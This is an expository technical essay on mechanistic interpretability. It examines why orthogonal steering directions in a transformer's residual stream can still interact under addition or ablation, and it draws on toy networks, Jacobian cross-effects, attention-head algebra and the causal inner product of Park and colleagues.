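# Representational independence: when orthogonal steering directions in a neural network still interact under intervention

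## What does orthogonality guarantee, and what would independence require?

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, transforms them over dozens of layers, and uses the final ones to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one axis per entry. Many properties, such as a text's sentiment, its language, or whether the model is about to refuse a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in that space. A steering direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) that changes a specific behaviour of the model when we add a multiple of it to the activations or remove the part of the activations that lies along it.

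The usual shortcut for judging whether two steering directions act separately is to check whether they are orthogonal. Orthogonal directions are at right angles, so their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis on why steering fails for some behaviours, sets out the common view that features with non-orthogonal directions are entangled, so changing one also changes the other. On this view, all feature directions would ideally be orthogonal, "so changing one leaves the others untouched."

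Steering along one of two orthogonal directions leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at the point of intervention, as a line of algebra proves. That component can still change later in the network.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has an unusually simple backbone. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called it the residual stream: a running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. The stream begins as the embedding of the token (the vector that the model has stored for it), and at any later point it is the sum of that embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. With x for the stream at one token position and l for the number of the layer, one layer does the following:

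x̃ₗ = xₗ + Attention(xₗ at this position and all earlier ones)

xₗ₊₁ = x̃ₗ + MLP(x̃ₗ)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately. The two equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each step. The stream has 1,536 numbers per token in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

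Elhage and colleagues describe layers as "reading" from the stream by linear projection and "writing" to it by addition. Since layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. The stream has so many dimensions that different layers can use different parts of it. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact."

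Much of the intuition that orthogonal directions are independent comes from this picture, which accurately describes how layers write to the stream but leaves out how they read from it. Whether two parts of the stream stay separate also depends on what later layers read, because a later layer's input weights can cover both parts at once.

Some newer models have hyper-connections, which means they carry several residual streams in parallel and join them through mixing matrices. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of such models, therefore has to specify a stream, as well as a layer and a token, for every intervention. The rest of this discussion covers ordinary models with a single stream.

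### Finding a direction and intervening on it

The commonest way to find a steering direction is to subtract two averages. For refusal, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, take the mean activation over a set of harmful requests, at a fixed layer and token position, and subtract the mean activation over a set of harmless ones:

d = mean of x over harmful prompts − mean of x over harmless prompts

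Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector, the difference-in-means direction. Researchers also take directions from linear classifiers trained on the activations, or search for them by gradient descent.

These methods do not all return the same vector, and even a single method's vector varies with the data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted directions for one unusual mode of response on each half of a set of test items. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical directions, 0 means orthogonal). Two ridge-regularised directions separated the held-out items about equally well, but their cosine similarity was only 0.29.

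A vector described as "orthogonal to the refusal direction" is always orthogonal to a particular estimate of that direction. If two estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.82, a unit vector exactly orthogonal to one can have a dot product as large as 0.57 with the other. Most such vectors would have a far smaller dot product, and estimates from a full dataset should agree better than estimates from halves of it.

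There are two common measures of how strongly an activation x expresses a direction. One is the dot product r·x, where r is the unit vector in that direction. It gives the length of the part of x that lies along r. Braun writes x as that part plus an orthogonal remainder, and treats the length as a continuous measure of how strongly the feature is present. The other is cosine similarity, which divides r·x by the length of x. The same intervention can change the two measures differently.

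Activation addition moves the stream a chosen distance α along the direction:

x′ = x + αr

The number α means little without the length of x, so α is best reported as a proportion of that length. Shi (2026) shows why in *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how models represent moral questions framed in terms of rules or outcomes. Shi used α between 40 and 60 on a Qwen model in a compressed 4-bit format, where the stream at the chosen layer had a length of about 430, so α was 9 to 14 per cent of the stream's length. Shi estimates that an uncompressed model of the same architecture, whose stream is about 50 long, would need an α of only about 7 for the same proportion. The matching value for a Llama model was 2.

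Directional ablation removes the whole component along the direction:

x′ = x − (r·x)r

Taking the dot product of both sides with r gives r·x′ = 0, so ablation leaves no component along r for any input. Addition shifts every input by the same amount, whereas ablation shifts each input by the size of its original component along r, so an input with no such component is unchanged.

As is common practice, Wollschläger and colleagues add or subtract a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and token position, because later layers may write it back into the residual stream. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) ablates directions for propositional facts in the same way, so that the model can never represent those directions in its residual stream.

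A variant measures the component from an average activation μ instead of from zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers the language in which a model writes, uses

x′ = x − ((x − μ)·r)r

The formula gives r·x′ = r·μ, so every input ends up with the average component along r. The paper describes this as zeroing the language coordinate, but the coordinate is zero only when measured from the average, and r·μ itself can be far from zero.

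### What the algebra protects

Now take two orthogonal unit vectors, r and v, and intervene on v. The expression of r afterwards is

after adding v: r·(x + αv) = r·x + α(r·v) = r·x

after ablating v: r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

In both lines, the middle expression contains r·v, which is zero, so the dot product of r with the activation does not change. Orthogonality guarantees only this. The guarantee holds for every activation, dose and network because the derivation uses nothing about the network. When the directions are not orthogonal, the same lines give the change in the dot product. For example, if r·v = 0.3, adding v at α = 10 raises the dot product by 3.

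Two directions picked at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are also almost always nearly orthogonal. *Steering the Language Axis* relies on this for its control experiments, which replace the language direction with random ones in 2,048 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in that space typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√2048, or 0.02. A dot product that small between two learned directions is therefore weak evidence that training has kept their functions separate, because chance alone would produce it.

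Orthogonality guarantees that ablating v leaves the dot product of x with r unchanged at the point of intervention, but cosine similarity can still change there because ablation makes x shorter. If x has a component of 3 along r, a component of 4 along v, and nothing else, its length is 5 and its cosine similarity with r is 0.6. Ablating v leaves the component along r at 3 but reduces the length to 3, so the cosine similarity rises to 1. This is an extreme case. If v accounts for a tenth of the length of x, ablating it raises the cosine similarity with r by about 0.5%. Some of a small change in cosine similarity may therefore come only from the change in length.

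What happens one layer later follows from the equations of the residual stream. The expression of r after the next layer is a sum of three terms:

r·xₗ₊₁ = r·xₗ + r·(attention output) + r·(MLP output)

Orthogonality guarantees only that changing the stream along v at layer l leaves r·xₗ unchanged. The attention and MLP outputs depend on the whole stream, including its component along v, and either output may have a component along r. Changing the stream along v at one layer can therefore change its component along r at the next. Wollschläger and colleagues present the identity for ablation as the reason people treat orthogonality as a sign of causal independence, then show that orthogonality doesn't reliably predict effects in later layers. They found a refusal direction exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

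There is an idealised setting in which orthogonality would be enough. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, begin from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which a change in one mechanism of a system neither informs nor influences the others. They model an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, suppose that the network recovers the strength of each feature by taking a dot product, and let the output depend linearly on the recovered strengths (up to the final conversion into probabilities). If someone now raises feature j by an amount δ, the recovered strength of every other feature k shifts by δ(fₖ·fⱼ). The paper bounds the resulting error in the output by two terms. One is the interference already present before anyone intervened. The other grows with

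δ² × the sum of (fₖ·fⱼ)² over all other features k

When all the features are orthogonal, both terms vanish, and intervening on one feature has exactly the intended effect. This theorem gives a reason to want orthogonality, but it assumes a single linear read-out after the intervention. That assumption fails when there are twenty more layers, each with attention and an MLP, between the intervention and the output.

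A model with more features than dimensions cannot represent them all in orthogonal directions, and Miller and colleagues, like many others, suppose that language models work this way. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest example, in which three independent concepts cannot all stay orthogonal in a plane, so moving one of them must move another. A lack of dimensions cannot explain interference between just two directions, since a plane has room for both to be orthogonal. If an orthogonal pair still interferes, the cause lies in what the network does with the stream afterwards.

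### Four meanings of "independent"

Some of the confusion in this area comes from authors using "independent" to mean at least four different things when they describe two directions.

Geometric independence is orthogonality, r·v = 0, which one can check from the two vectors without running the model. It depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying vectors. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, and in the version by Park and colleagues (2024), concepts that do not logically interfere are orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* explains that this means orthogonal under a suitable "causal inner product", which need not be the ordinary Euclidean one. Wollschläger and colleagues cite Park and colleagues' work to warn that ordinary orthogonality does not justify causal conclusions, though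 they add that independent directions were almost orthogonal in that work's experiments.

The values r·x and v·x are statistically independent across a set of texts if knowing one gives no information about the other. To test this, we run the model on many texts and record both values for each, without intervening on the model. The answer may change with the choice of texts.

Two directions are representationally independent if intervening on one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at the layers of interest. Wollschläger and colleagues formally defined the term in 2025 for ablating either direction, with cosine similarity as the measure.

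Functional independence is defined for a particular output, such as the probability of a refusal, and a particular scale for measuring it. Two interventions are functionally independent if their joint effect on that scale is the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is the joint effect minus that sum.

Steering a model towards positive sentiment also makes it refuse harmful requests less often. Braun reports this result from Zou and colleagues (2023) as an example of entanglement between non-orthogonal features. The two directions may overlap, but the drop in refusals doesn't establish this, because it would also occur if they were orthogonal and a later layer used sentiment as one of its cues for refusing.

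### Orthogonal directions, dependent expressions

Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that geometric independence does not guarantee statistical independence. They study when a concept such as "stripes" matters to an image classifier's score. In the simplest case, the score is a dot product w·H, where H is the model's random internal representation of an image, and the amount of the concept in the image is another dot product, c·H. The score and the concept can be statistically dependent even when w and c are orthogonal.

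The counterexample is a vector H drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius one. Let w and c point along two different coordinate axes, so that their dot product is zero. The score is then the coordinate H₁ and the amount of the concept is H₂. All the squared coordinates of H must add up to one. If H₁ is 0.9, the square of H₂ can be at most 0.19, and so H₂ lies between −0.44 and 0.44. If H₁ is 0, then H₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. Knowing one coordinate narrows the range of the other, and that is statistical dependence. (The published proof writes each coordinate as the positive square root of what the others leave over. The others really settle only its size and leave its sign open, which does the argument no harm.)

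H₁ and H₂ are also uncorrelated by symmetry, because large values of one occur equally often with positive and negative values of the other. So zero correlation does not establish statistical independence either.

In high dimensions, the dependence in the sphere example is too small to matter much in practice. It arises through the squares of the coordinates, whose correlation is −1/(n−1) in n dimensions, which is −0.5 on an ordinary sphere and about −0.0005 in 2,048 dimensions. The example shows that orthogonal coordinates can be dependent, but it is little guide to how strong the dependence is elsewhere. In a language model, a more ordinary source of dependence is the texts. If two directions are both strongly present on harmful requests and both absent on harmless ones, their expressions will rise and fall together across a mixture of the two kinds of request, even if the directions are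 orthogonal.

Statistical independence does not imply orthogonality either. Teneggi and Sulam construct, in three or more dimensions, a random unit vector whose projections on w and c are independent although w and c are not orthogonal. If the vectors may have any length, a simpler example works in two dimensions. Let A and B be independent random numbers, and let H = (A, B − A). The projection of H on (1, 0) is A, and its projection on (1, 1)/√2 is B/√2, because the two A's cancel. These projections are independent, although the two directions are only 45 degrees apart.

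Neither property determines the effect of an intervention. In the sphere example, the score w·H depends statistically on the concept, yet adding any multiple of c to H leaves the score unchanged, by the guarantee above.

Shi's study is a current example of this mixture. Shi trained one classifier direction to track a question's framing, meaning whether it appeals to a rule or to consequences, and another to track whether the right judgment is permissive or prohibitive. In the Qwen model, the correlation between the two expressions was 0.030. Shi describes this as "informational independence" and elsewhere cites the low correlations as geometric orthogonality. Strictly, it is neither, because a low correlation falls short of statistical independence and in general equals the cosine between two directions only if the activations vary equally in every direction. A low correlation is also likely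 whatever the model's internal structure, because the training set contains exactly 180 examples of each combination of framing and judgment. This makes the two labels uncorrelated, so two directions that each track one label closely will tend to be nearly uncorrelated as well. The figure does support Shi's narrower claim that the model does not place framing and judgment on a single axis.

### Two toy networks

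The difference between representational and functional independence is subtler, since both concern interventions. Two networks small enough to compute by hand pull them apart.

In both, r and v are orthogonal unit vectors. The first-layer activation has component a along r and component b along v, and the input has a = 1 and b = 2. All ablations happen at the first layer.

In the sum network, the second layer adds half of the v-component to the r-component, which becomes a + 0.5b. The network outputs this new r-component. In the product network, the second layer leaves a and b unchanged and writes their product, a × b, along a third direction orthogonal to r and v. The network outputs this product.

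| Ablated at the first layer | Output of the sum network | Output of the product network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| r | 1 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the sum network, ablating v leaves a at 1 in the first layer, as orthogonality guarantees, but reduces the r-component from 2 to 1 in the next layer. This is a large cross-effect, so the pair fails any test of representational independence. Ablating r doesn't change the v-component, but a criterion that requires no effect in either direction still fails. Ablating either r or v alone lowers the output by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The effects on the output add exactly, so there is no interaction despite the cross-effect.

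The product network shows the opposite pattern, an interaction with no cross-effect. Ablating v leaves the r-component at 1 at both layers, and ablating r leaves the v-component at 2, so the pair is representationally independent as measured by dot products. Yet ablating either direction alone lowers the output by 2, and ablating both also lowers it by 2, whereas adding the separate effects would give 4. This happens because each direction affects the output only while the other is present.

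So neither test can replace the other. If an experimenter measures only how strongly the activations express each direction, the product network will pass, even though neither of its directions affects the output without the other. The sum network will pass if the experimenter checks only whether effects on the output add up, but that check misses that half of the effect that seems to come from r comes from v.

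The toy networks also show why a claim of functional independence needs to state the scale on which the output is measured. In the product network, the output is 2 when a is 1 and b is 2. Raising only a to 2 adds 2 to the output, and raising only b to 3 adds 1. Raising both adds 4, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. The same interventions show no interaction when the output is measured by its logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

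The effect of an ablation also depends on where it is applied. Experimenters commonly ablate at every layer. In the sum network, ablating r this way also removes the later r-component, including the half that came from v, so the output falls to 0 instead of 1. Ablating r now lowers the output by 2, ablating v lowers it by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 2. The effects no longer add, even though the network only performs addition. They interact because ablating r at every layer also blocks the path by which v reached the output.

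A small effect of order is sometimes taken as evidence of functional independence. Shi steered along one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 10, then swapped them and measured how much the order mattered. The mean difference was 0.719, against an average of 0.915 for a hundred random pairs of directions, which Shi reads as consistent with functionally independent pathways. This is suggestive at best, because the result lies at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, so about eight in a hundred had a difference as small or smaller. The larger problem is that a test of order doesn't test for interaction. In the product network, adding to a and then to b at the first layer gives exactly the same output as adding to b and then to a, yet the two still interact. A difference between the orders doesn't prove an interaction either, because swapping the directions also changes the layer at which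 each is applied, and a direction may have more effect at layer 5 than at layer 10 regardless of the other direction.

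## How can purely linear steps couple orthogonal directions?

A layer adds its output to the residual stream, and addition does not mix orthogonal directions. But the layer computes that output by multiplying the stream by matrices of learned weights, and a matrix can turn one direction partly into another. For example, the second layer of the sum network leaves r, or (1, 0), unchanged but turns v, or (0, 1), into (0.5, 1), which reduces the angle between them from 90 to 63 degrees.

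Few linear maps preserve right angles. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) classify changes of representation by what they preserve. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings preserve angles. A general invertible linear map preserves only coarser properties, such as which points lie on the same line. Ordinary training does not restrict a layer's weights to the angle-preserving maps.

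Even a map that preserves every angle can couple two directions. A quarter turn in the plane of r and v keeps them orthogonal, but it moves v to where r was. Researchers usually measure the expression of r with the same vector r at every layer, so steering along v changes that measurement if the map gives v a component along r.

### The first-order cross-effect

Let x be the stream at an earlier layer and y the stream at a later one. Let J be the derivative of y with respect to x, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in y changes with the j-th number in x. Adding a small multiple αv to x changes y by about αJv, and so changes the expression of r, measured by dot product, by

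change in r·y ≈ α rᵀJv

To first order, the cross-effect of v on r is rᵀJv, where J is the Jacobian of the map from x to y. If that map is linear, this is exact at any steering strength. Ablation subtracts (v·x)v from x, so its first-order effect on r is −(v·x) rᵀJv, which depends on the input even when J is constant.

For a single layer, J is the identity matrix I plus a matrix M, the derivative of what the layer adds. Then rᵀJv = r·v + rᵀMv, and orthogonality removes only the first term.

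With two layers, whose added parts have derivatives A and then B, the product (I + B)(I + A) gives

rᵀJv = r·v + rᵀAv + rᵀBv + rᵀBAv

The last term can couple v to r even when neither layer does so alone. Suppose the first layer reads v and writes 0.4 times as much along a third direction u, and the second reads u and writes 0.5 times as much along r. Then rᵀBAv is 0.2, but the terms with A or B alone are zero, so inspecting each layer separately would reveal no v-to-r connection. Over twenty layers the expansion has more than a million terms, some positive and some negative, so large effects may cancel to a total of zero.

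J is generally not symmetric, which is why v can affect r while r leaves v alone, as in the sum network.

This does not make strong coupling likely for an arbitrary pair of directions. If M were an unstructured random matrix in 4,096 dimensions, Mv would point in a random direction, and its component along r would typically be about 1/64 the length of Mv. A large cross-effect needs weights that specifically map v toward r. Training may well produce such weights when both directions are relevant to the same behaviour.

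The cross-effect can also be written as (Jᵀr)·v. The vector Jᵀr is the gradient of the later expression of r, so it is the earlier-layer direction that raises that expression fastest. To first order, steering along v leaves that expression unchanged exactly when v is orthogonal to Jᵀr, so the dot product to check is (Jᵀr)·v rather than the usual r·v.

### Through one attention head

An attention head has two pairs of weight matrices. The query and key matrices set the attention pattern, which gives each token position weights, adding up to one, over itself and the earlier positions. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head takes from those positions and what it writes. If we hold the pattern fixed and ignore normalisation, the head is linear.

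At each source position j, W_V compresses the stream xⱼ into a short value vector. The head averages these value vectors using the attention weights aᵢⱼ, and W_O expands the average into a vector that the head adds to the stream at position i:

head output at i = W_O × (sum over j of aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ)

Now add αv at position j. The value vector there changes by αW_V v, the output at i changes by α aᵢⱼ W_O W_V v, and the expression of r at i changes by

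α aᵢⱼ rᵀW_O W_V v = α aᵢⱼ (W_Oᵀr)·(W_V v)

The right side contains a dot product between two short vectors inside the head. W_V v is what the head reads from v, and W_Oᵀr lists how strongly each of the head's internal dimensions writes along r. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, with W_V v = (0.6, 0) and W_Oᵀr = (0.5, 0.3). The dot product is 0.3, so with an attention weight of 0.4 and α = 10, the expression of r rises by 1.2. If W_Oᵀr were (0, 0.5) instead, the dot product would be 0. The head would still read v and write along r, but what it read from v would not affect what it wrote along r. The angle between r and v in the stream does not determine the result in either case.

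The cross-effect can appear at a different token from the one we intervened on. If the attention weights are unchanged, editing the value vector at one position changes only that position's contribution to the head's output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this linearity in a steering method that rescales value vectors.

If we add v at every position, the attention weights drop out because they sum to one. The change along r is then α rᵀW_O W_V v for any text, so we can compute it from the model's weights alone. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors for reasoning, derives this result for a whole attention layer, also without normalisation.

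Some evidence suggests that refusal steering works largely through this linear route. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes a "steering value vector" for each head, which is the steering vector after it passes through that head's value and output matrices. It finds that the steering vector acts mainly through attention values, MLPs and the final prediction step. Freezing the query and key computations at every layer reduced performance by only 8.83 per cent.

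The route through attention may matter less in other cases. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that a steering vector inserted after a layer's attention performed as well as one inserted before it, and concludes that the earlier vector did not act through attention. Equal performance doesn't quite show this, because the later vector can include the constant term that the value and output matrices would have added.

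An MLP couples directions in a similar way. It multiplies the stream by input weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by output weights. For a small change around a given input, each hidden unit k acts as a multiplier with some slope sₖ, so the MLP contributes

the sum over k of sₖ (r·outₖ)(inₖ·v)

where inₖ and outₖ are the unit's input and output weights. A unit couples v to r if its input weights overlap with v, its output weights overlap with r, and its slope is not zero. Unlike the head's matrices, the slopes depend on the input.

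### Reading with a vector and adding a vector

In rᵀJv, we add v to the stream and use r to read from it. Yao and colleagues point out that these two roles behave differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, with A invertible, a steering vector v becomes Av. A read-out w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, applied to w) to give the same number for each activation. The change of coordinates therefore preserves the dot product w·v of a read-out with a steering vector, but it can change the dot product of two steering vectors.

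A difference-in-means direction r is a vector to add to a model's activations. Using it to read an activation x as well, by computing r·x, assumes that the Euclidean inner product is the right way to turn a steering vector into a read-out. Directional ablation relies on the same assumption, since x − (v·x)v reads x with v and then subtracts a multiple of v. Activation addition doesn't, because it only adds the vector.

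The best-known challenge to that assumption is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which concerns the last step of a language model. The model turns the context x into a final vector λ(x), has an unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Suppose every γ is replaced by Aγ + β and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector. Each dot product λ·γ then changes only by a term that is the same for every word, which cancels when the model normalises the probabilities. The model's outputs are therefore identical, but the Euclidean angles between word vectors can change almost arbitrarily. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for all these sets of angles.

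Linearity is less fragile. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds in either all models with the same output distribution or none of them.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product based on what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once. A concept's direction is the difference between the unembedding vectors of words that differ only in that concept. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

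Any inner product in d dimensions has the form ⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀMw, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The Euclidean product has M = I. To find a causal M, Park and colleagues suppose that one exists and that the directions g₁ to g_d of d mutually separable concepts form a basis. G is the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled to have length one under M.

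1. The columns are orthogonal and of length one under M, so GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The vector Mgₖ reads the amount of concept k in a word, because its ordinary dot product with gₖ is 1 and with every other gⱼ is 0.
3. Assume that the amounts of two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Learning that a word is French, for instance, gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Then gᵢᵀM Cov(γ) Mgⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.
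4. GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is therefore a diagonal matrix, which we can call D⁻¹. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹ by step 1, Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.
5. Choose D = I. Then Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

The last step is a convention, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for picking D. It assumes that every concept varies equally across the vocabulary. Step 4 also implies that GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D. Since D is diagonal, the d basis concepts are orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ whichever D is chosen, but a wrong choice distorts lengths and the angles between other directions. I worry more about the earlier premises, since a model with 4,096 dimensions would need 4,096 mutually separable concepts.

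Whether two directions are orthogonal depends on the inner product, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the gender direction be g₁ = (1, 0) and the language direction be g₂ = (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart under the Euclidean product. Adding or subtracting each direction gives four word vectors: "king" is −g₁ − g₂, "queen" is g₁ − g₂, "roi" is −g₁ + g₂ and "reine" is g₁ + g₂. Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Then g₁ᵀMg₂ = 0, so gender and language are orthogonal under the causal product. The axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal under the Euclidean product, but their causal product is −1, which puts them 135 degrees apart under that product.

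Suppose we want to steer the model towards French by adding a vector to λ. We could add the language direction g₂, or we could add Mg₂ = (0, 1), which comes from the causal product. The table gives the change in each word's score, its log-probability before normalisation.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score change from adding g₂ = (1, 1) | Score change from adding Mg₂ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
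| king | (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| queen | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +3 | +1 |

Adding g₂ favours French, but it also favours "queen" over "king" by 2. Adding Mg₂ favours French by the same amount for both genders, without favouring either gender. This is an instance of Park and colleagues' theorem that a steering vector of this kind changes the probability of its own concept but not of any separable one. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this lack of effect on separable concepts causal selectivity.

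The steering vector for gender is Mg₁ = (1, −1). Its Euclidean dot product with the other steering vector, (0, 1), is −1, so the two are not orthogonal. They still affect the output completely separately, because each is orthogonal to the other concept's read-out.

In the same example, ordinary ablation removes the component of λ = (p, q) along the language steering vector (0, 1), leaving (p, 0). The model's preference for "roi" over "king" changes from 2p + 2q to 2p, so some language preference remains whenever p is not zero. To remove it all, we would have to measure the preference with g₂ and subtract along Mg₂, which leaves (p, −p).

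### How well does the causal product fit real models?

Park and colleagues estimated the causal product for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts that ranged from verb endings to language pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under it, and most of the exceptions were related concepts. To their surprise, the Euclidean product also did fairly well on LLaMA-2, though it put the direction from frequent to infrequent words close to many separable concepts. On Gemma-2B, the Euclidean product failed to capture the concepts' meanings, while the causal product still worked. Euclidean angles therefore seem to be more misleading in some models than in others.

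Near-orthogonality is common in high-dimensional spaces, so finding it is weaker evidence for the framework. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch later extended the framework, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality found there is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In a longer version of the critique, they add that it appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ is equivalent to rescaling the space so that word vectors vary equally in all directions, and this rescaling can itself produce near-orthogonality. The steering experiments are better evidence. On LLaMA-2, adding the estimated gender vector made "queen" more likely relative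 to "king" without changing the likelihood of "King" relative to "king", as the theory predicts.

In a larger test, *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used the causal product to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models, and found no benefit. The method rescaled each language's space with its own covariance before rotating one onto the other. It beat plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of 68 comparisons, while a control that kept the covariance's eigenvalues but randomised its eigenvectors (the directions they belong to) won 51.0 per cent. The result counts against using the causal product to match languages, but it doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal within a single language.

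Acharya and colleagues also found that concept directions taken from final-layer activations lie mostly where the unembedding vectors vary least, while differences between unembedding vectors lie where those vectors vary most. They present this "dual geometry" as a discovery from the failed test. It is also roughly what one would expect from Park and colleagues' formula, because multiplying a word-side direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ magnifies its low-variance part.

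### When does training produce Euclidean orthogonality?

If the loss doesn't fix the inner product, why does the Euclidean one work as well as it does on LLaMA-2? In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) point to gradient descent. They model language with a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each combination of concepts corresponds to a distinct next word, and a context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. Their theorem covers two concepts that are separated in the dependency graph. It assumes that every combination has positive probability and that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly.

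In a context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two word vectors. If the context also reveals that the next word is English, these odds stay the same because both words are English. The resulting shift in the context vector must therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the word vectors. If this language shift also points the same way as the language difference between word vectors, then the word-vector directions for gender and language are orthogonal too.

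The Euclidean product enters through the extra condition, which Jiang and colleagues prove gradient descent can produce. In a simplified part of the training problem, with one concept and vectors that start orthogonal and equally long, gradient descent aligns the two sides. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.97. The alignment is only partial in LLaMA-2, and Jiang and colleagues warn that their conditions can fail in real models.

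The argument about "queen" and "king" seems to hold even if gender and language are correlated. Both words are English, so learning that the word is English does not change the odds of one against the other. This fits the simulations, in which dependent concepts were also nearly orthogonal. This kind of orthogonality is therefore weak evidence about whether two concepts are related in the world.

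*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives the structure of an image encoder's output from a desired ability rather than from a model of the data. Classifiers trained on any valid subset of concept combinations must label every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever subset they were trained on. The paper also assumes two values per concept, a fixed encoder, and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Under these conditions, each image's vector is a sum of one part per concept, and the difference between the vectors for a concept's two values is orthogonal to the corresponding difference for any other concept.

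This again happens because the direction that reads a concept aligns with the direction that adds it. Gradient descent on this loss converges to the classifier with the widest Euclidean margin between the classes. Under the paper's conditions, that classifier's weights point along the difference between a concept's two values. Flipping another concept must not change the classifier's output, so the weights are orthogonal to the other concept's difference. The two concepts' differences are therefore orthogonal to each other.

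Real encoders meet these conditions only in part. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, a sum of one part per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Encoders in which it explained more of the variance generalised better to unseen combinations. The average cosine similarity between different concepts' directions was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities from every valid training set is a demanding idealisation.

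### What this leaves open in the middle layers

Steering usually happens in a network's middle layers, but these results are about its end. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Jiang and colleagues give each context and word its own freely trainable vector, so their model has no layers. Uselis and colleagues treat everything before the final linear classifier as part of the encoder.

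The argument that outputs do not determine the inner product also does not carry over unchanged. Yao and colleagues show that it depends on the part of the network. Inside an attention head, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the attention scores, so angles between keys are not properties of what the model computes. Position encodings restrict the choice of matrix but do not remove the problem. This change does not affect the residual stream, so it does not rule out claims about angles there. Normalisation also gives some reason to use the Euclidean inner product in the stream, because it divides by a Euclidean or nearly Euclidean length.

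Yao and colleagues accept that when a researcher steers a particular model, the angles given by its one set of weights are facts about that model. But they ask for evidence that the angles are stable across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

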